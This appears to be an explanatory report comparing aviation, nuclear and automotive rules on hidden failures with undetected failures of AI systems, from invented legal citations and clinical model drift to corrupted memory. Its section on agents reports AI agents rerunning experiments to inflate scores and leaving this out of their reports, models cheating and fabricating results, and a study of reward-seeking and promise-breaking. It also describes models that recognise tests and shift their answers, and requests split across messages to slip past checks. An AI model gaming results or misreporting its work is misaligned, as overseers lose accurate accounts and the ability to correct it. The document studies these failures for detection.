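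The FAA originally proposed that every significant latent failure it allowed to remain should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring between inspections. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would apply even if four or five separate things had to go wrong before anyone was in danger. The agency moved the figure into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply with (b)(4). A manufacturer can also comply by showing that the failure would never stay latent for more than one flight. If neither is practical, it must still keep the failure's latent period as short as it can. The FAA accepts, for example, that a complicated check may be safer every few months in a maintenance hangar than every week beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to make a mistake.

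Requirement (b)(4) does not apply if the system would still meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions with the latent failure already present. Suppose an aeroplane has three independent pumps and needs only one. The manufacturer assumes that the first pump has failed unnoticed and calculates the chance of losing the other two. If the result is still below one in a billion per hour, (b)(4) requires nothing more. The FAA added this exception, which the European rule lacks, at Garmin's request, reasoning that treating the failure as certain is the most cautious assumption available. The FAA still advises manufacturers to consider whether a failure that could remain hidden for the aeroplane's whole life needs a periodic check.

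Paragraph (b)(5) is stricter. It applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that:

- it would be impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults, for example with a monitor or another backup;
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the chance that further failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour at most;
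- the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with the same second failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The last condition prevents a manufacturer from dividing one large risk into several small ones. If two latent failures could each turn an engine fire into a catastrophe, and each has a probability of 0.0006, each is below the limit, but their total of 0.0012 is above it.

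Paragraph (c), on indicators, requires the aeroplane to inform the crew about unsafe conditions in time for them to take corrective action. The draft required the applicant to provide this information. Canada's regulator pointed out that a manufacturer might take this to mean a manual or a training course, so the FAA changed the wording to make the aeroplane and its systems the source. A separate rule in the eCFR, section 25.672, requires a warning for failures of automatic systems that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about them. The warning must be clear to the pilot "without requiring his attention", so a small light that a busy pilot has to look for would not be enough.

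An indicator can also fail. If a fault and the loss of its alert would together be catastrophic, the FAA requires that combination to be as unlikely as any other catastrophic failure. Manufacturers must also consider false alerts. When a safety analysis relies on the crew to respond, the manufacturer must check that the sensors detect the problem and that the crew will recognise the signal and can be expected to act in time. The manufacturer does not have to estimate how often crews will err, because the FAA considers such estimates infeasible. If the signal is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew succeeds.

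Paragraph (e) makes necessary maintenance checks mandatory. The manufacturer must list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, and an airline cannot drop them. Airbus suggested that the rule describe the checks as detecting failures, since they do not stop a part from failing. The FAA kept the word "prevent" because the checks are meant to find the first failure before a second one makes it dangerous.

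A mandatory check is of little use if mechanics cannot reach the part. Section 25.611, which appears in the FAA's *§ 25.603 Materials* (2014), requires a means of inspecting each item that is practicable for its inspection interval. It also requires access for lubrication, adjustment and the replacement of parts that normally need replacing. If looking directly at a structural element is impracticable, the manufacturer may rely on techniques such as ultrasound, provided it shows that they work and describes them in the maintenance manual. The manufacturer has to show the regulator that its means of inspection is practicable, whereas the worker burned at the dryer in Allen v. Heil had to persuade a court that the inspection port was impractical.

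Section 25.607, in the same group of rules, requires two separate locking devices on any removable bolt, nut or pin whose loss could prevent a safe landing. As with other backups, one device can break without any obvious effect, so mechanics still need to inspect both.

### How long may a failure stay hidden?

The limit of 1 in 1,000 determines how often a part needs checking. Let r be the part's chance of failing in any one hour and T the number of hours between checks. Assume that each check finds any failure and that repair is immediate.

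Just after a check, the chance that the part has failed is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−rt), which is very close to rt when rt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line to about rT just before the next check, so its average between checks is about half of that, or rT/2.

For a part that fails at a rate of two in a million per hour, the results are:

| Hours between checks | Average chance that the failure is present (rT/2) | Chance just before a check (rT) |
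|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

In Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, the FAA multiplies the failure rate by the exposure time, so the limit applies to rT, which is higher than the average. Mechanics must therefore check this part at least every 500 hours. If the limit applied to the average, they could wait 1,000 hours.

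Meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit does not make the aeroplane safe enough by itself. A catastrophe also requires the second failure, and if the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. To keep the total at one in a billion per hour, the second failure can have a chance of no more than one in a million per hour:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Paragraph (b)(5) on its own would allow a second failure ten times as likely, at 1 in 100,000 per hour. Combined with a latent probability of 1 in 1,000, that gives one catastrophe in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. The manufacturer must therefore reduce one of the two probabilities. If it cannot make the second failure rarer than 1 in 100,000 per hour, it has to reduce the latent probability to 1 in 10,000, which for the part in the table means a check every 50 hours.

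The FAA set separate limits because the one-in-a-billion target, which already covers the combination, is an average over all flights. The agency also wanted to control what it calls specific risk, the danger on a particular flight that has a particular fault. Suppose a latent failure is present on 1 flight in 100,000, and the second failure has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The average risk of the combination is then one in a billion per hour, but passengers on a flight with the latent failure face a risk of 1 in 10,000 every hour, which (b)(5) does not allow.

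Conversely, when the second failure is very rare, the manufacturer may be tempted to neglect the latent one. In an example from the FAA's guidance, a latent failure occurs at a rate of four in a million per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The second failure is so rare that the chance of both is only one in a billion on a flight of two and a half hours. The design still fails the test because the probability of the latent failure, 4 in 1,000, exceeds the limit. Checks every 250 hours would bring it within the limit.

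The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials setting standards for Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from failures in aircraft systems. They decided that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed an aeroplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the number because it considers the safety record since then acceptable, but it does not accept a calculation as proof if experience shows that the supposedly improbable condition can happen.

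The arithmetic also assumes a constant failure rate, which suits many electronic parts but not one that wears down. The wringer pin was unlikely to fail in its first year and likely to fail in its third, so a replacement date would have been more useful than checks at fixed intervals. The arithmetic further assumes that the two failures are independent, which they may not be if, for instance, the same mechanic makes the same mistake on both valves.

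Design mistakes are even harder to put into the formula. A software error does not appear at a steady rate per hour, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. For such systems it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing, reviewing and testing requirements and code, with more rigour where an error would be more dangerous. Anyone who models an AI rule on this one would have to deal with the same difficulty.

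### Looking for failures that have already happened

Airlines had a method for planning such checks long before 2024. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, written for the US Department of Defense in 1978, the United Airlines engineers Nowlan and Heap first asked whether the crew would notice a part's failure during their normal duties. If not, they called the part's function hidden. This applied both to parts that run throughout the flight, like a fire detector, and to parts on standby, like a fire extinguisher.

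Nowlan and Heap counted the increased risk of a multiple failure as the consequence of a hidden failure, so that maintenance planners would not dismiss hidden failures as harmless. Planners schedule a failure-finding task, which tests whether the part still works, only if preventive tasks would not work well enough. If testing cannot keep the part dependable enough either, the designers may have to change the equipment.

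The formula rT/2 helps to set the interval. Suppose a factory wants an emergency shut-off valve to be out of action no more than 1% of the time on average, and such valves fail about once in ten years. Setting rT/2 equal to 0.01 gives T = 0.2 years, so the factory would need to test the valve about every ten weeks. It would need to test twice as often if it applied the 1% limit to the moment just before each test, as the FAA does with its own limit.

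A test can also create a latent failure, for example if a mechanic disconnects a fire extinguisher to check it and forgets to reconnect it. Testing more often is therefore not always safer, particularly when the test takes equipment out of service.

### Latent faults in car electronics

Carmakers cannot rely on owners to test a steering computer every few hundred hours. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, puts more emphasis on faults that the car itself can detect. It is not a statute, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it.

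Under the standard, a fault is latent if it is dangerous only in combination with another independent fault and neither the car's safety mechanisms nor the driver detects it within a set time. Engineers use the latent-fault metric to measure how well a design deals with these faults. They add up the failure rates of the safety-related hardware, then subtract the rates of faults that would be dangerous on their own, which have a separate metric. The latent-fault metric is the percentage of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that are not latent.

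Suppose faults in a steering circuit occur at a total rate of 200 per billion hours. Of these, 2 are dangerous by themselves, which leaves 198. If 15 of the 198 are latent, the metric is 1 − 15/198, or about 92%. The target is at least 90% for functions in the standard's most demanding safety class and at least 80% for the class below. If the designers removed a self-test that runs when the car starts, and the latent rate rose to 30, the metric would fall to about 85%, which is too low for the most demanding class.

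The metric is easy to compare across designs, but it measures the share of faults that escape notice, whereas the FAA limits rT, the chance that a particular fault is present. Harmless faults improve the score, so a circuit can do well partly because it has many parts whose failure does not matter. The standard therefore also limits how often random hardware faults may lead to danger, and engineers have to consider how long latent faults last when they calculate that rate. Like the FAA's arithmetic, both measures leave out software errors, which the standard handles through requirements on the development process.

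### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. The hold suddenly lost pressure, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables beneath it. The crew landed in Detroit, and everyone survived.

The NTSB found that the latches had not closed properly. A baggage handler had struggled with the door and forced its outside handle down with his knee. The handle was not supposed to go down unless the latches had closed, because it also moved pins that could slide into place only then. But the linkage bent under the force, so the handle went down as if the door had locked, and the warning light in the cockpit stayed off.

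The NTSB recommended a change to make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins had engaged. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, issued instructions to strengthen the linkage and add a small window through which ground staff could look at a locking pin. The FAA did not require the changes at the time.

On 3 March 1974, the same door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The aeroplane crashed in a forest, killing all 346 people on board. It had the window but not the complete modification to the linkage, although the manufacturer's records listed it as complete. The French investigators also found that someone had misadjusted the mechanism, so the pins did not extend far enough and the cockpit light went out before the door had locked.

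Nobody checked the pins through the window before take-off. The man who closed the door did not know what the window was for and could not read the languages on the notice beside it. The investigators also said the window was too narrow for easy inspection.

The window was reasonable because it let a person see the pin without depending on the light. It failed because the airline had not ensured that someone who understood it would look through it before every flight. The light didn't require ground staff to make this check, but the faulty adjustment that left the door unlocked also turned the light off. An indicator offers little protection if the fault it is meant to detect can also disable it. The NTSB's original recommendation was better than either because even an untrained person would find it hard to miss a handle that will not close.

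### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump problem shut down one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light in the control room came on when the system sent electric power to open the valve and went out when the power stopped. When it went out that morning, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light was working as designed. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate, led by John Kemeny, found that it showed only the command to the valve, not the valve's position.

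The operators had other clues. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to high temperature readings. Instruments on the tank that collected the escaping water would have helped, but they were behind the main control panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Another instrument made the cooling system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor core eventually melted.

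The operators also discovered, eight minutes into the accident, that two valves on the backup water supply were closed. A routine test meant to find latent failures had probably caused this one. The most likely explanation is that someone closed the valves for the test two days earlier and did not reopen them. Lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

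The relief valve's light showed the command sent to the valve, so it could not have revealed a stuck valve even when it worked as designed. A command is easier to display than a position because the electrical signal already exists, while measuring the position requires a sensor on the valve or in the pipe beyond it. The two usually agree, so operators come to treat the command as the position. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show whether such valves were open, using a position sensor or a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe.

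### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle at which air meets the wings. If their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots were supposed to see the message "AOA DISAGREE". Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display of the angle. More than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert, according to a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft.

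Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of delivering the first aircraft. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a software update three years later. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after a crash.

In October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on one of its aircraft. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, a system called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down because the faulty reading made the angle appear too steep. The crew regained control and landed. The captain reported the warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, and mechanics worked on the systems those warnings indicated. The next morning, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

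Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the crash. Their reasoning concerned the mechanics at least as much as the pilots. No disagree message appeared on the earlier flight, so its captain could not report one and the mechanics lacked that clue to the misaligned sensor. They might not have found the fault even with it. The alert also would not have stopped MCAS, and a crew struggling to keep the nose up might not have had time to use it.

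The alert's failure was itself latent, because pilots without a working alert saw no message whether the sensors agreed or disagreed. An airline could have found the problem by feeding the system two different readings, but it had no reason to run that test on a feature it believed was standard.

In its current guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that indicators work when their safety analysis relies on a person responding to them. It also treats the loss of an alert as a failure condition in its own right. These provisions might still not cover an alert like this one, because Boeing maintained that pilots did not need it to fly safely. Mechanics and pilots may come to depend on an indicator that the manufacturer regards as an extra, and they cannot allow for its failure unless someone tells them about it.

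## Which failures of AI systems stay hidden from users and deployers?

It is more useful to sort the hidden failures of AI systems by why people miss them than by which part failed. Aircraft engineers can list the parts that might fail unnoticed and estimate how often each one does, but nobody can draw up such a list for a modern AI model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and few of them have a separate function that could fail on its own.

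Some wrong answers look just like right ones, and a system can lose accuracy while its output keeps the same form. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, sometimes report more success than they achieved. Training may also give a model a tendency that appears only under certain conditions. Errors can build up in a system's memory or over a series of updates. A single incident can fit several of these descriptions.

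### Wrong answers that look right

Roberto Mata was injured on a flight to New York in August 2019 and did not sue the airline, Avianca, until February 2022. The time limit was two years, so Mata's lawyers had to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused it. Their brief cited six judicial opinions that did not exist. ChatGPT had generated them, along with quotations. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume and page number, a named appeal court and the ruling the lawyers needed. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers at first vouched for them.

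*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes this and several similar cases. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. Some cited invented cases, and others misquoted opinions or misstated their rulings.

An invented citation has no visible defect, unlike the gearshift knob in *Mickle v. Blackmon*, which had visible cracks. No part of the system has broken either. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and a well-formed citation can be a likely continuation whether or not the case exists. The lawyer therefore has to look up the case, because taking the system apart would not help. Looking it up takes a minute or two, so the failure is inspectable as long as somebody checks every citation.

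Checking a few citations is much less effective than checking them all. If one of a brief's 20 citations is invented, a lawyer who checks five at random has a one in four chance of finding it. The chance is lower still if the lawyer reads the opening pages carefully, finds them accurate and reads the rest less carefully.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that this is when the danger is greatest. They built a very simple mathematical model of how a language model weighs earlier text when choosing what to write next. In their simulated legal brief, the output gives two items of neutral fact, then six of correct law, then an invented case. They chose the model's numbers themselves, so the simulation illustrates how a fabrication could follow a run of good work but does not show how often this happens. Their practical point, which does not depend on the model, is that lawyers are most likely to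 want help with unsettled questions, on which there are few real cases to cite.

### Accuracy that declines unnoticed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports that four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation became less accurate over the 18 to 24 months after deployment, even though nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. One was a prediction tool that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

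The sepsis tool slowly became worse at ranking patients. Before deployment, it had an 80% chance of scoring a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. This fell to 79% in the first six months of use and 75% afterwards.

Calibration deteriorated sooner than the ranking of patients by risk. On the usual interpretation of Kopanitsa's figures, patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 45% in the first six months and 40% after that. Predicted risks also came to differ more between patients than real risks did. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have seen almost nothing wrong in the first six months.

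As the decline occurred, more of the hospital data the tool relied on was missing when it calculated a score, including recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not yet arrived. Changes in the patients' demographics had little association with the decline. The study does not prove that missing data caused the decline, and four anonymous systems in one organisation are a small sample. But the mechanism is plausible, because a tool that receives less information can still produce a score that looks the same as before.

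Unlike the wringer, whose pin wore down, the sepsis tool stayed the same while the hospital around it changed. An engineer who compared the installed software with the approved version would have found no difference.

Confirmed diagnoses also arrived late. Staff usually knew within 3 to 14 days whether a patient had sepsis, but confirming a diagnosis for one of the other tools took two to eight weeks. Even then, one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a tool's risk estimates are accurate. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and 40 of them become ill. With a perfectly calibrated tool, between 40 and 60 would become ill about 95% of the time, so the hospital could not yet be confident that anything was wrong. If it saw ten such patients a month, collecting this much data would take ten months.

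The tool can also affect the outcomes that people would use to check it. If a correct warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records.

A larger American study shows how hard it can be to say what has gone wrong. The Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million veterans on their estimated risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. Of those scored in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The researchers estimated that this change produced 18,288 more false positives.

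But the tool's high-risk group still included about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died, almost the same share as before. Those outcomes had fallen from 3.8% of all veterans to 3.0%, while the group still contained a tenth of all veterans. Most of the decline therefore came from high scores indicating a lower risk than before, not from worse ranking. Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the model without the inputs that had shifted most or had the most influence, but the decline remained, and they could not trace it to a particular input.

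The study found no significant decline before the pandemic, so these failures do not necessarily develop at a steady rate. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes them as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites research in which accuracy fell over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this does not mean 91% of pathology tools will deteriorate.

Hospitals have known for years that AI tools can fail unnoticed. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania Health System found that a tool for predicting cancer patients' deaths had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic. Scientific American reported that an earlier sepsis tool from the software company Epic was substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says that the tool improved outcomes and that a newer version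 performs better.

### Faults that affect only some inputs

An AI tool can work well on most of the data it receives and badly on the rest, or it may never receive some of the data. By contrast, a wringer pin that has worn too short is defective whatever goes through the wringer.

*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluated a commercial tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons. Of 5,523 scans, the tool never analysed 1,179 (21.3%). Certain scans of the heart and neck arteries were not sent to it at first. Three patients whose scans it never analysed had confirmed clots, and the researchers found these cases later by searching the written reports.

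The tool found 21 of the 32 clots in the scans it analysed, or 66%. Counting the three clots in scans it never received lowers the figure to 60%. A test of the software alone would not have revealed the missing scans, because the fault was in how the software was connected in this deployment. If the display does not show radiologists which scans the tool has analysed, the absence of an alert could mean that there is no clot, that the tool missed one or that it never received the scan. Pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem when the sensor-disagreement message failed to appear.

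Averages can also hide weaknesses. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that Siemens machines make up 16% of the machines in England's screening programme but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI tool. Compared with human readers, screening with the AI tool found a larger share of cancers on images from Hologic machines and a smaller share on images from Siemens machines, although there were few Siemens cases. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers on most machines but only 60% on a make that takes 16% of the images. Its overall rate would be about 85%, which might not cause concern.

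The same study notes that software upgrades by an X-ray manufacturer have changed an AI tool's performance. This can happen without the AI developer or the hospital changing the tool, and the manufacturer may have no reason to tell the developer about the upgrade.

Failures sometimes stay hidden because no one ever learns the correct answer. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* compared three commercial tools that look for small growths on lung scans. No independent radiologist had read all the scans, so the researchers could not count the nodules that all three tools missed. Many of the tools' findings also went unconfirmed, because doctors do not usually take tissue samples from small nodules that they find by chance. Later events may never reveal whether a small spot on a scan mattered.

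### Agents that overstate their results

When an agent finishes a long task, it often writes a summary of what it did. People who rely on the summary are trusting the agent to check its own work.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new way to train AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. It then compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

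GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment. The researchers lowered this to 15% because the method made training much slower and some of the gains came from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents' reports made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the agents reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Both had identified this in their working logs as a way to inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted them. Owen and Bye do not decide whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

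Reruns can mislead a reader who sees only the best run, because the reader cannot tell how many others there were. If a useless method has a one in ten chance of producing an impressive score by luck, the chance of at least one impressive score in ten runs is about 65%.

Most individual statements in the two reports were accurate, but the reports misled, mainly by omission. They described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Two newer models could draw on the published method, which was probably in their training data. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its report did not mention the source.

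OpenAI had already acknowledged a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, according to the company's safety documentation, the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The independent evaluator METR tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable.

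In the Epoch AI test, people found the problem because they had the agents' full logs, a known baseline and a human result to compare with. Many users have only the final report. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, most evaluations of AI research ability cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. Overstated results are likely to go undetected for longer in open-ended work, where checking them may take nearly as much effort as redoing the work.

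An AI agent both does the work and reports on it, so one fault can corrupt both, whereas a worn pin in a machine doesn't change the maintenance log. The DC-10 had a similar problem, in which one fault affected both the door lock and its warning light.

### Tendencies that appear only in some conditions

A model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than to recognise signs of disease. It looked accurate until it was given X-rays for which the hospital no longer helped predict pneumonia.

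The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, were looking for a similar problem in language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They want the model to do what users and developers intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned to do what was intended, and no ordinary test can distinguish them.

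The experiment therefore had to separate what the grader wanted from what people wanted:

1. The researchers took a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that had included no safety training, and made two copies.
2. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.
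3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

They then subtracted one rate from the other:

grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and the leaders prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and the leaders prefer A)

If the first copy used style A in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model's answers favoured the leaders.

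The documents had to put the grader and the leaders in conflict. If they had covered only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too. The researchers used training documents instead of instructions because a model may respond to an instruction about a grader as if it were a test.

They repeated this for four checkpoints from different stages of training. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between the users' preferences and the leaders', with no grader involved.

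The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), also covers honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish the job without it. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
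|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If testers had examined only the late copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, they would have seen a model that usually kept its promises and would have had no sign of the 87%. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

The researchers tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leaders or users. It usually identified the right party, although the results were weaker for the user-pleasing model. The main findings come from one training run, mostly short tasks and checkpoints without safety training. The invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce such a tendency, but it does not show how common the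 tendency is in products people use.

Testing an AI system can change how it behaves. Højmark and colleagues include selected transcripts in which models recognised that they were being tested and chose their answers accordingly. A good test result for such a model may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Failures that build up over time

Many AI systems now save information from one session and use it in later ones. Suppose an accountant pastes an email into an assistant, and the assistant wrongly records that a client is exempt from a tax. The next five monthly returns repeat the mistake. A colleague who checks June's return against May's finds that the two match, and becomes more confident that both are correct.

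*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most neglected AI failures have four features, all present in this example. They are plausible enough to pass for ordinary work. They are spread across models, databases, tools and people, so no single output contains the whole fault. They extend over time, and they weaken the people and procedures that would otherwise have caught them.

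Some of the earlier cases share these features. The lung-clot tool's missing scans came from a connection between systems, and the sepsis tool's decline took months. Kasneci and Kasneci add that people stop checking a system that is usually right, which makes its later errors harder to find.

An attacker can also split a harmful request into a series of messages that each look harmless. Testers who judge one message at a time may approve all of them.

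Their perspective paper organises existing ideas and research rather than measuring anything new, and it gives no estimate of how common these failures are. The studies it cites on memory mostly involve deliberate attacks, in which researchers plant false information or extract private data. The two authors acknowledge that these studies do not establish how often the problem occurs in deployed systems. The evidence is therefore weaker here than for declining accuracy or overstated results. The lack of numbers is not strong evidence that these failures are rare, though, because people are unlikely to count failures they rarely notice.

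Corrupted memory is the failure in this section most like mechanical wear. If each session has a 1% chance of saving a false note that nobody removes, the chance that the memory contains at least one after 50 sessions is about 40%. The FAA's arithmetic for hidden failures is similar, but it relies on a known failure rate, and nobody knows that rate for a typical assistant. If the developer gives people access to the saved notes, they can inspect them and delete the false ones.

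Updates are harder to inspect because a new version may change behaviour in ways that its release notes do not mention. To trace a problem to an update, someone has to know which version was running when the problem occurred. For medical AI, *From model failure to system harm* reports that records link software updates to later adverse events only incompletely. If a hospital notices more errors in May, it might not be able to find out whether they began with an update in April.

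### Who could see the failure first?

The party best placed to notice a failure does not always have a reason to look, and it can lose its ability to notice. A hospital whose radiologists read every chest X-ray can compare their findings with the AI tool's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this comparison is lost when the tool reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The hospital could still compare some findings by having radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays.

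In the table, "first" means the party that could normally detect the failure earliest if it made a reasonable effort.

| Hidden failure | Who could see it first | What they could do | Why the others may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answer | User | Look up the source or check the claim | The developer and deployer rarely examine individual answers |
| Declining accuracy | Deployer | Compare a large number of outputs with later outcomes | The user sees one case at a time, and the developer often lacks the outcomes |
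| Poor results on certain inputs | Developer, if its tests include those inputs; otherwise deployer | Break results down by patient group, machine and scan type | The user may see too few cases of each type |
| Inputs that never reach the system | Deployer | Compare the number of cases sent with the number analysed | The developer's tests do not cover the deployer's connections |
| Overstated results from an agent | Deployer, if it keeps full logs | Compare the agent's report with its actions and repeat important tests | The user may receive only the report |
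| Tendency that appears only in some conditions | Developer | Compare checkpoints and test altered copies of the model | The deployer and user usually cannot retrain the model or see earlier versions |
| False information in memory | User, if the saved notes are visible; otherwise deployer | Read the notes and trace where they came from | The developer may have no access to the deployer's records |
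| Changed behaviour after an update | Developer | Run the same tests on the old and new versions | The deployer and user may not know that the version has changed |

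## How well can present methods reveal hidden AI failures?

Some evidence of an AI system's failures comes from the system itself, including its confidence scores, self-reports and written reasoning. Logs kept by other software, later outcomes and outside audits provide evidence that does not depend on what the system reports. Tools that read a model's internal activity are partly independent, because the examined model does not write their output, although another model often does.

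Independent checks matter because the fault may lie in the reporting itself, as it did with the valve light at Three Mile Island. Suppose an agent's final report leaves out 10% of its errors, and a check of the logs also misses 10%. If the report and the check miss errors for unrelated reasons, only 1% of errors escape both. Asking the agent for a second report may add nothing, because it could leave out the same 10%.

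### Confidence scores and abstention

Some systems compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and others ask the model to check its answer. In symbols, the score is perfectly calibrated if, for every stated confidence p:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three easily confused tasks that a developer needs to do: score answers so that right ones rank above wrong ones, convert the scores into accurate probabilities, and set a cut-off below which the system withholds its answer. A score can keep ranking cases well while its calibration worsens, as happened with the sepsis tool in its first six months of use.

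Developers can correct a confidence score by fitting a curve to past answers. The logistic method converts a raw score s to 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), and the developer chooses a and b to fit the corrected scores to how often past answers were right.

Withholding uncertain answers is called abstention. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool receives 1,000 questions and is 95% confident in its answers to 400 of them, 80% for 300, 60% for 200 and 50% for 100.

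| Lowest confidence accepted | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no refusals) | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| 60% | 900 | 160 | 18% |
| 80% | 700 | 80 | 11% |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 5% |

At the strictest setting, the tool withholds 190 wrong answers and 410 right ones, and somebody else has to deal with all 600 questions.

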